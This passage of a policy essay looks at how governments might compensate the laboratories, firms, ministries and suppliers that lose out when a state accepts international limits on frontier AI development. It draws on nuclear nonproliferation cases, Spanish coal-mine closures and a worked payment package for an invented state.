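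| Permission for American firms to sell nuclear technology | American firms and their Ukrainian customers | In early 1999 Ukraine still preferred Russian contractors |

Washington also offered up to $6 million for Ukraine's Science and Technology Center, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kiev Drops Nuclear Deal With Iran* (1998). This was more than Ukraine spent on the centre, but the money was meant for weapons scientists and was of little use to a turbine maker.

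The investment scheme, the Kharkiv Initiative, was the only part designed for the people who had lost the contract. By the time the two governments signed it in December 1998, it also covered small businesses, services, privatisation and regional planning. The Jamestown Foundation saw a political motive on the Ukrainian side, since Kuchma needed votes in Kharkiv and his allies ran the region. Spreading the benefits made electoral sense but left less for the factory.

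Even that benefit depended on private investors, whom the American government could encourage but not command. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright acknowledged this when she said that investors "move their capital where it is safe". Zaborsky judged in 1999 that the initiative appeared to have stalled. The February 1999 issue of its newsletter listed ten local enterprises looking for investors and one American joint venture, which dated from 1994 and so was not a result of the deal.

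Turboatom's managers did not much want a foreign investor. When the government later tried to sell a quarter of the company, its chief engineer, Mikhailo Virchenko, told journalists that a large turbine maker would buy it only to get rid of a competitor. He wanted orders instead, and the factory found some on its own, including turbines for China and an Indian hydroelectric station. It also began making smaller machines for sugar plants. By then its output was rising, though it still complained about losing the Iranian business.

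The help with nuclear fuel eventually led to an agreement for the American company Westinghouse to supply fuel for six of Ukraine's 15 reactors. McPhee (2015), in *The Competition for the Ukrainian Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, describes the 17-year project that ended in this agreement and writes that American concern about proliferation prompted it. World Nuclear News' *Westinghouse wins Ukraine fuel supply deal* traces the trial assemblies to an American grant made in 2000. The dates suggest that the project grew out of the bargain over Bushehr. If so, the most valuable part of the compensation went to a different Ukrainian company and came too late to help most of the people who had lost the turbine order.

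Restraint by one supplier achieves little if another can take the order. After Ukraine withdrew from the Iranian reactor project, Russia said that it would make the turbine itself, according to the Arms Control Association. The reactor was connected to the Iranian grid in 2011. American officials had expected Ukraine's withdrawal to delay the project, and it may have done so, but the project had many other problems.

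### New work in Argentina and Brazil

The governments of Argentina and Brazil turned against nuclear weapons around 1990 because free-market reformers had come to power. Anything their nuclear staff received afterwards therefore did not cause the decision, though it may have made the decision easier to accept.

Some Brazilian and Argentine nuclear specialists became inspectors for ABACC, the joint agency that the two countries founded in 1991, which sends specialists from each country to check the other's sites. ABACC created few full-time jobs, because most inspectors keep their ordinary posts at home and travel when the agency needs them. But the work gave them some standing abroad and a new use for their expertise, since an engineer who has run an enrichment plant knows where somebody else might hide one.

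More importantly, the agreement let the laboratories continue most of their work. Brazil's navy kept enriching uranium and pursuing its plan for a nuclear-powered submarine, under inspection. Restraint ruled out the weapon but left most of the budgets alone, so the rents at stake in the price formula were small. Critics can fairly reply that the agreement also left Brazil able to build a weapon faster than most countries.

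INVAP, a state-owned Argentine engineering company that grew out of the national atomic energy commission, helped build a secret uranium-enrichment plant, which Argentina revealed in 1983. It also exported research reactors, and finished a small one for Algeria in 1989, before Argentina renounced nuclear weapons. Its exports were therefore an existing business that restraint could hurt or help, rather than a reward for restraint.

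Argentina's nuclear restraint at first hurt INVAP. In 1992 the Argentine government cancelled the company's planned sales of nuclear equipment to Iran under American pressure, as Ukraine did with Turboatom six years later. Restraint probably helped INVAP later. Argentina joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of states that coordinate their controls on nuclear exports, in 1994 and the NPT in 1995. In 2000 INVAP won a bid to build Australia's new research reactor. It is hard to imagine a company from a country suspected of wanting the bomb winning that contract. The work also suited the skills INVAP's engineers already had. Turboatom's managers wanted replacement work of that kind, but the United States did not provide it.

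Reactor exports are also a slightly strange reward for giving up nuclear weapons, because they keep engineers busy by giving another country some of the same skills. The research reactors were under international safeguards, but there is a trade-off between keeping a coalition content and preventing the spread of its knowledge.

### Does civilian help feed the coalition?

The audit of IPP raised the fear that money meant to draw scientists away from weapons work might strengthen institutes that could build weapons. Several political scientists have looked for this effect across many countries by studying civilian nuclear assistance, on which governments have spent far more than on IPP.

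In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann analysed more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced a security threat. This held even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. Fuhrmann argues that civilian help lowers the expected cost of a bomb and makes leaders more confident of getting one. In the price formula, these effects lower C and raise p, and both changes raise the price of restraint.

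In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied a narrower kind of help. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs a technical cooperation programme that pays for projects in medicine, farming and nuclear power. Brown and Kaplow separated out the projects related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the chain of processes from mining uranium to dealing with used fuel. They found that countries receiving this kind of help since 1972 were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. It makes sense that the type of project should matter, because hospital staff don't learn about enrichment by using a radiotherapy machine.

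Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) reached a more reassuring conclusion, that the link between having a nuclear power programme and seeking or acquiring weapons is overstated. Miller accepts that power reactors add to a country's technical ability, but argues that they also attract attention, which makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect, and give foreign suppliers something to withhold. In the mid-1970s, for example, South Korea gave up plans to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium after the United States threatened its access to finance for power reactors.

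Fuhrmann and Miller disagree partly because they count different things. Fuhrmann counts agreements, many of which a country signs at the start of its nuclear development, when it may still be deciding whether it wants a bomb. Miller counts power programmes, which tend to come later and are expensive to put at risk. A training course and a billion-dollar power station both give a government skills, but the government has much more to lose once it has the power station.

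Another part of the dispute arises because a risk can increase and still be low. Suppose 60 countries receive help and six of them start a weapons programme, while 40 receive none and one of them starts a programme. Help is then associated with a fourfold increase in risk, from 2.5 to 10 percent, yet 90 percent of recipients never start a programme. A researcher could accurately report either fact. This doesn't explain the whole dispute, because Miller also doubts that there is such an increase for power programmes.

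Selection effects make all three findings uncertain. A government that secretly wants a bomb has a strong reason to ask for civilian help first, in which case the ambition causes the help. Supplier governments may avoid countries they distrust, which would make the help look safer than it is, or favour allies in dangerous regions, which would make it look more dangerous. Statistical controls can allow for a recorded conflict with a neighbour but not for a prime minister's private decision. Only about 20 countries have seriously pursued nuclear weapons, so classifying two or three doubtful cases differently can noticeably change the results.

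The combined evidence is strong enough to make a payer careful about the kind of work it funds. Brown and Kaplow's distinction is probably the most useful part, because it comes from comparing projects within one aid programme. Funding an institute to do work that uses the dangerous skill carries more risk than funding it to do work far removed from that skill.

### Spain's coal miners

Spain's deal with its last coal miners had nothing to do with weapons, but it is one of the few attempts to compensate a coalition that social scientists have evaluated using a comparison group. In October 2018 the Socialist government agreed with the mining unions and employers to close most of the remaining coal mines by the end of the year. Older and longer-serving miners could retire early, and others would get retraining or work cleaning up the pits. The government promised about €250 million for the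 mining regions over the following decade.

Diane Bolet, Fergus Green and Mikel González-Eguino (2024), in *How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy*, estimated how this affected the Socialist vote at the general election of April 2019. They compared the change in the party's share in coal-mining municipalities with the change in similar municipalities without mines. This removes the effect of lasting differences between the two groups, such as mining areas' old attachment to the left, and of any national swing that affected both equally. The Socialists gained roughly two percentage points more in the mining municipalities.

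A party that closes mines would normally be expected to lose votes in mining areas, so even no effect would have been notable. The government's bargaining with the unions helped, because union leaders could then tell their members that the deal was acceptable. Kharkiv's factories had no such role in the talks between Washington and Kyiv, and their managers called the result a betrayal.

The study is a limited guide to buying restraint. European Union rules already required loss-making mines that took state aid to close by the end of 2018, so the miners could influence the terms but could not have kept their jobs by refusing. There were also few miners left. Just over a thousand miners and contractors were expected to lose their jobs, so €250 million came to nearly €250,000 for each of them, although much of it was for the wider region. The same generosity would have been hard to afford when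 Spanish coal employed tens of thousands.

The vote also took place only six months after the agreement, before most of the money could have been spent, so it measured whether people liked the promise. Voters may also support a deal that a coalition with a veto opposes. For example, voters in a mining town can reward the government for looking after miners while the mine's owner still objects.

### What would carry over to AI

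The most successful payments in these cases gave people a close substitute for the particular thing they were going to lose. Early retirement suited a miner of 50, and a reactor contract in Australia suited INVAP's engineers. The Kharkiv Initiative, however, offered a factory that wanted orders a chance to meet investors. If the survey is right, grants to individual Russian scientists probably worked too, because the scientists had so little else. Money for the institutes themselves has the worst record, since they could use it to hire replacements.

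It is less clear whether payment ever changed a government's decision. Ukraine faced a threat to its aid, the Spanish mines faced a legal deadline, and Argentina and Brazil had new presidents who already wanted to stop. In each case, something else had weakened the coalition before anyone compensated it. The payments may only have made the decisions politically easier, rather than turning refusal into acceptance.

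Payments to individual scientists are the least likely to carry over to AI. A Russian physicist in the 1990s might stay in civilian research for a few thousand dollars because his realistic alternative was driving a taxi. An AI engineer whose national laboratory closes can apply to a private developer in another country. Suppose she earns $150,000 at the laboratory and could get $400,000 abroad. Keeping her at home on other work would take a supplement of perhaps $250,000 a year, more than 60 times the average IPP payment per person, which was not an annual payment.

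But a payer might not need to keep a scientist who can do better abroad. She loses no rent when the national programme ends, so she has less reason than a miner or a Soviet bomb designer to fight for it. (She may have stayed for patriotic or family reasons, but money would replace little of that loss.) The people with most to lose are those whose position cannot move, such as the director of the institute, the officials who run the programme, the owners of a national champion that lives on public contracts, and residents of the town with the data centre. They resemble Turboatom and the Spanish mining towns more than they resemble the scientists in Ball and Gerber's survey.

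When a Russian physicist became a trader, the world had one fewer person working on weapons. But an AI engineer who leaves a closed national programme for a leading American or Chinese developer may help frontier AI advance a little faster, even though her country has kept its promise. Paying only the countries that are behind could therefore supply staff to the leading countries, unless the agreement restrained them too.

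The research on nuclear aid suggests some caution about what the remaining staff do next, and AI makes the problem harder. The IAEA can tell a radiotherapy project from an enrichment project by the equipment. But an AI laboratory that moves from frontier models to medical ones may keep the same chips and software and much of the same staff, and it could return to frontier work within weeks if the agreement broke down. Inspectors could monitor how the laboratory uses its chips, as ABACC's inspectors do with uranium. Without that, a payer would struggle to know whether the laboratory had changed its work or only its description of it.

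## Benefit packages aimed at the coalition

Several researchers have proposed rewarding countries that accept limits on AI. Their proposals mostly describe what a country would get and seldom say who in the country would receive it. A reward that doesn't reach the people resisting a deal may do little to win them over, as happened with Turboatom in Kharkiv.

### Whom the existing proposals would pay

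Clare and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), list three things a leading country could share: resources for developing AI (such as chips and data), access to finished models, and money. They leave open who in the recipient country should get the money. If it went straight to individuals, outsiders would decide how to divide resources within another country. If it went through the government, politicians might interfere. Neither route would ensure that a laboratory about to close received any of it.

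Shared computing power would go to AI developers first, so it is more likely to reach a coalition. But Clare and colleagues mainly have low- and middle-income countries in mind. ICT4Peace (2026) also proposes packages of energy, computing and training for the developing world. The governments of Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates run some of the largest AI programmes and do not need development aid.

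In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes giving recipient states subsidised access to frontier models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing capacity to run them, training, and cash. He thinks that recipients should take the lead in choosing among these benefits. If the AI ministry chooses, it will presumably prefer the benefits it would administer, and local firms could earn money by adapting models or hosting the computers. Some of the benefits would therefore reach a domestic coalition, although O'Keefe did not design them for that purpose. He treats domestic interests mainly as a threat to compliance, because he worries that governments will be lenient towards their national champions.

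Cash may not buy restraint for long, according to *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary GovAI draft that models a technology race between a leader and a laggard. Suppose the leader would pay $4 billion a year while the laggard is two years behind, $2 billion when it is three years behind, and nothing after that, because the laggard could no longer catch up. The laggard knows the payments will end, so it plans to start racing before they do. The leader expects this and won't make the last payment, which gives the laggard a reason to start racing even earlier. The same reasoning rules out each earlier payment, so the two never make a deal. A single large payment also fails, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway.

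In their alternative, the leader compensates the laggard with technology, handing over an older discovery each time it makes a new one. The gap never grows, so the laggard could always start racing again, and the leader keeps sharing to prevent that.

Stafford and Trager treat each state as a single player and count its firms' research as its own. The laggard gains from the deal partly because it no longer has to pay for research, but its laboratories would lose that funding. In one of their numerical examples, the deal works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it would rather race, and if it is three or more behind, the leader would rather stop sharing. If a coalition made the deal less attractive to the laggard's government, that government might accept only when it was three discoveries behind, when the leader would no longer offer the deal.

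Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, want mid-sized economies to build frontier models together, which is the opposite of restraint, but they say more than the others about what particular people would get. Researchers would get substantial salaries to return home, and firms would get cheap licences to build products on the joint models. They say less about who would lose. The partnership would have fewer main sites than members, so some national laboratories would miss out, and the blueprint sets aside nothing for the owners of a national champion that had hoped to build the frontier model itself.

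### Matching benefits to members

None of these proposals matches benefits to particular coalition members. The matches below are inferences from the price formula and the historical cases, and nobody has tested them on an AI programme.

| Member | Possible benefits | What they replace | What they leave unpaid | Ability to restart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers | Computing time, access to leading models, posts in joint projects | Tools and interesting work | The prestige of leading a national effort | High, if they keep training smaller models |
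| Firms | Licences, hosting, deployment contracts, shares | Sales and part of the firm's value | The hope of very large profits | Moderate, since the training team may leave |
| Ministries | A budget and the job of running inspections | Posts and authority | The minister's promise of a national model | Low, since officials cannot train models |
| Suppliers | Orders for permitted data centres | Sales | Faster growth | High, since most of the chips can also train models |

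Researchers could get computing time through the cloud. Clare and colleagues point out that a provider can adjust or withdraw cloud access at any time, and might be able to classify what its customers are running. But researchers who want to invent new kinds of model need direct control of the hardware. A service with ready-made tools is easier to supervise but less interesting to use.

Laboratory directors may care more about posts in joint projects. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes one model for governing such a project, which requires every member state to agree to each decision. A project run this way could offer many prestigious posts and achieve very little, but that might not matter much if its purpose were to make restraint acceptable.

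The same paper notes that AI executives receive much of their pay in shares, so their wealth depends on their company profiting from frontier AI. Suppose investors value a national champion at $900 million, of which $150 million reflects the chance of reaching the frontier. That $150 million disappears when the government signs the agreement, and a contract earning $30 million a year above ordinary profit would take five years to replace it. Shares in another business would replace it sooner. But shares in a leading foreign developer would give the champion's owners an interest in frontier AI continuing, and they would lose again if the agreement later restrained the leaders. Shares in a company that hosts and sells permitted models would mostly avoid this problem.

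A ministry would lose less from restraint than its budget suggests, because most of the money goes to firms and chip makers. Its officials would lose posts, authority and attention. They could regain some of each by staffing an inspectorate, but they would then be inspecting laboratories they had recently funded, so foreign inspectors would need to work alongside them.

Domestic suppliers may need little or no payment, because they could still sell equipment for running existing models. Even the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues allows this at monitored sites.

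The proposals differ on whether a country should keep the ability to restart. O'Keefe worries that a recipient could leave the agreement and take the shared chips and model weights with it. Stafford and Trager want the recipient to keep a credible threat to resume, because otherwise the leader would stop providing the benefits. A compromise would be to keep restarting possible but make it slow and visible. For example, the country could keep its engineers and chips but spread the chips over several sites, without the fast connections that large training runs normally use. If restarting took six months, other governments would have time to respond, and the leader would still have a reason to keep providing the benefits.

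### A package for an invented state

In this invented example, a government plans to spend $3.5 billion over five years trying to build a frontier model. Of this, $600 million goes to the coalition as rent and $2.9 billion is the social cost. The attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, which would be worth $250 billion, so the expected gain is $2.5 billion and the country loses $400 million on average. But the government gives the coalition's rents an extra weight of 1, which adds $600 million to the value it places on the attempt. Its reservation price for giving up the attempt is therefore $200 million, if paid as a general transfer. Because the coalition can block a deal, however, its members must receive benefits worth the full $600 million they would lose.

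| Recipient | Benefit over five years | Total spending ($ million) | Paid by foreign governments | Worth to the recipient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 researchers | Computing time and posts in joint projects | 150 | 150 | 100 |
| National champion | Contracts to supply AI to public services | 1,000 | 150 | 150 |
| The champion's owners and staff | Shares in a company that sells permitted models | 150 | 150 | 150 |
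| AI ministry | An inspectorate and a model-testing office | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Domestic suppliers | Orders for permitted data centres | 1,000 | 150 | 150 |
| Total | | 2,400 | 700 | 600 |

The contracts and orders cost much more than they are worth to the firms, because most of the money pays for real work. In each case, $850 million of the $1 billion buys services or equipment for the home government, and the other $150 million is the firm's rent. The home government pays the $850 million from money it had set aside for the frontier model, and foreign governments pay the rent. This leaves $1.8 billion of the original budget unspent. The package assumes that the country has a use for the services and data centres, and the real cost is much higher if it does not.

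The package would fail if ministers mistakenly believed that the chance of success was 2 percent. Their reservation price would then be $2.7 billion, and the targeted benefit would have to rise from $600 million to $1.35 billion. An independent estimate that corrected the mistake would save foreign governments about $750 million, so it should come before any negotiation over amounts. Each side could choose one team of engineers with no stake in the programme and pay it a fixed fee whatever it concluded.

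The teams could start with published costs. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading computing cluster will cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028, and the leading training run $6.6 billion by 2028. They caution that these figures are unreliable. Even so, a government with $3.5 billion in total seems unlikely to keep up unless its engineers have a much cheaper method.

Once the governments agree on a sum, the payments could follow in this order:

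1. At signing, the home government declares its AI chips and where they are. Foreign governments deposit the first year's $110 million with a development bank in another country and start paying for the inspectorate, since nobody can verify anything without it.
2. When inspectors have counted the chips, the researchers get their computing time.
3. After six months without a banned training run, the contracts and orders begin.
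4. Each later year's money goes into the bank before the year starts, and the bank releases it after each successful inspection.
5. The owners and staff of the national champion receive half of their shares after three years and the rest after five.

If the government restarted its programme after a year, the foreign governments would have lost at most $110 million, about a sixth of what they had promised. They could then switch off the researchers' cloud access and cancel the shares. If the foreign governments missed a payment, the recipients would keep the money already in the bank, and the government could resume its programme after three months' notice.

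Inspectors would need continuous records of how the country used its chips, because occasional visits could miss banned training. A thousand chips like those in Britain's Isambard-AI, running at 40 percent of their peak speed, could pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about a month.

Finke, discussing when to lift limits on AI, suggests that states may trust a condition more if it has worked in earlier agreements. The same is probably true of conditions for payment. Inspectors have decades of practice counting nuclear equipment, and counting chips is fairly similar. They have no comparable experience judging the purpose of a training run, so payments should depend on such judgements as little as possible.

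### Objections to paying a coalition

In the example, the coalition would receive the same $600 million if the project went ahead, and the country would lose another $400 million. That can justify the payment even though it seems unfair to pay people who lobbied for a bad project. The argument holds only if the coalition can block the deal, because if the government would have stopped anyway, the payment gives the lobby money without changing the outcome.

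The recipients would also be far better off than most people. The 400 researchers would each get benefits worth $250,000, while nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, according to Clare and colleagues. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that past benefit-sharing in health and space rarely reduced imbalances of power, and that sharing AI could become another way for the United States and China to compete for influence. A package for engineers in a fairly rich country would do nothing about either problem. Governments should treat it as security spending and not take the money from their aid budgets.

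Payments may encourage other groups to start programmes or to organise. If foreign governments paid $700 million to each of the 67 countries in CNAS's index, they would spend nearly $47 billion. They could limit this by paying only for work that had begun before a fixed date and that inspectors judged capable of breaching the agreement. But if governments moved the date once, people would be less likely to believe the next one. Another approach, closer to O'Keefe's, is to give every member cheap access to models whether or not it has a programme. The larger payments to coalitions would then be made once, for early members only, and starting a programme later would bring nothing extra.

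Money from abroad can also discredit the people who receive it. An opposition party could call the laboratory's director a foreign agent, and the director might refuse the money to avoid this. Foreign governments could reduce this risk by paying into a joint fund, with the home parliament approving the rules for distributing it and the sums and recipients published. Some directors would still refuse, and parliament might reject the deal, but a secret deal that leaked would probably be worse for everyone involved.

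Foreign governments could also use benefits to pressure a country. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends that the United States use chips as leverage in deals with countries that could side with either it or China. Clare and colleagues warn that a leading state might restrict a technology that would have spread through trade anyway, then ask for concessions in return for lifting the restriction. A chip licence would fit this description if the country could have bought the chips freely a year earlier. To prevent this, negotiators could agree to count something as a benefit only if the country could not have bought it before talks began.

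### Breaking out and failing to pay

The nuclear cases suggest that paying skilled people can help them do the work the payer wants to prevent. For AI, Clare and colleagues warn that sharing technology could narrow the gap between leaders and laggards and tempt a laggard to join a race it would otherwise avoid. Remote access reduces this danger because a researcher can use a leading model without having its weights.

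But remote access also lets the provider withdraw the benefit, so the control that protects the provider tends to make the recipient less secure. A government that had given up its own programme in return for access to Claude Fable 5 would have had little to fall back on when the United States cut off that access in June 2026.

Neither side can be completely safe, but they could divide the risk. The country could host, under inspection, enough chips to run the models it depends on, and buy access from developers in more than one country. A third government could keep the weights of an older model and hand them over if the supplier cut off access without cause. O'Keefe's worry about a recipient leaving with shared weights would still apply, though an older model would do less harm if misused.

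Recipients also have good reason to doubt promises of money. Clare and colleagues note that in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in aid. Brookings reports that suspicion about American trustworthiness is growing rapidly, yet Japan, South Korea and the EU are among the 24 signatories of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. Governments evidently sign agreements with partners they do not fully trust when they lack a better option, but they may ask for more compensation. Depositing each year's money in advance should reduce the extra amount they ask for but not eliminate it, because a legislature could still refuse to fund the following year.

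The deposits do not solve Stafford and Trager's problem either. If the leading countries keep advancing, the restrained country falls further behind each year, its threat to restart becomes less worrying, and the payers have less reason to renew the deal. A package like this one is therefore more likely to last as part of an agreement that binds everybody, including the leaders, because the gap then need not grow.

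### People who gain from restraint

Domestic rivals can also defeat the coalition without buying it out, as reformers who wanted open trade did with the nuclear establishments in Argentina and Brazil. In an AI dispute, such rivals might include the finance ministry, universities that lose staff to the programme, and software firms that would rather see public money spent on using AI than on training it.

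In the hypothetical state, restraint saves the government $1.8 billion. If it promised $300 million of that to universities and hospitals, they would have a reason to oppose restarting the programme, and foreign governments would not have to pay more. The promise would also involve less foreign interference, because the money would come from the country's own budget.

CNAS (2025) advises the United States to support useful AI applications abroad, partly to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier computing. This support would create business for local firms that apply AI. It might also lower the reservation price directly, because a country has less need for its own frontier model when good alternatives are available.

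Foreign governments could also publish the independent estimates, so that a finance minister could check the laboratory's figures before a budget meeting. Publishing them would cost almost nothing and may be the best value in the package. Supporters of the programme would probably call the estimates foreign propaganda, so it would help if local engineers helped produce them.

Any package also creates a group of people who want it to continue, as the American grants for Russian scientists did. The inspectorate would have to last as long as the restraint does, but the other payments could have end dates. For example, the extra money on contracts could shrink by a fifth each year, giving the firms time to find other customers.
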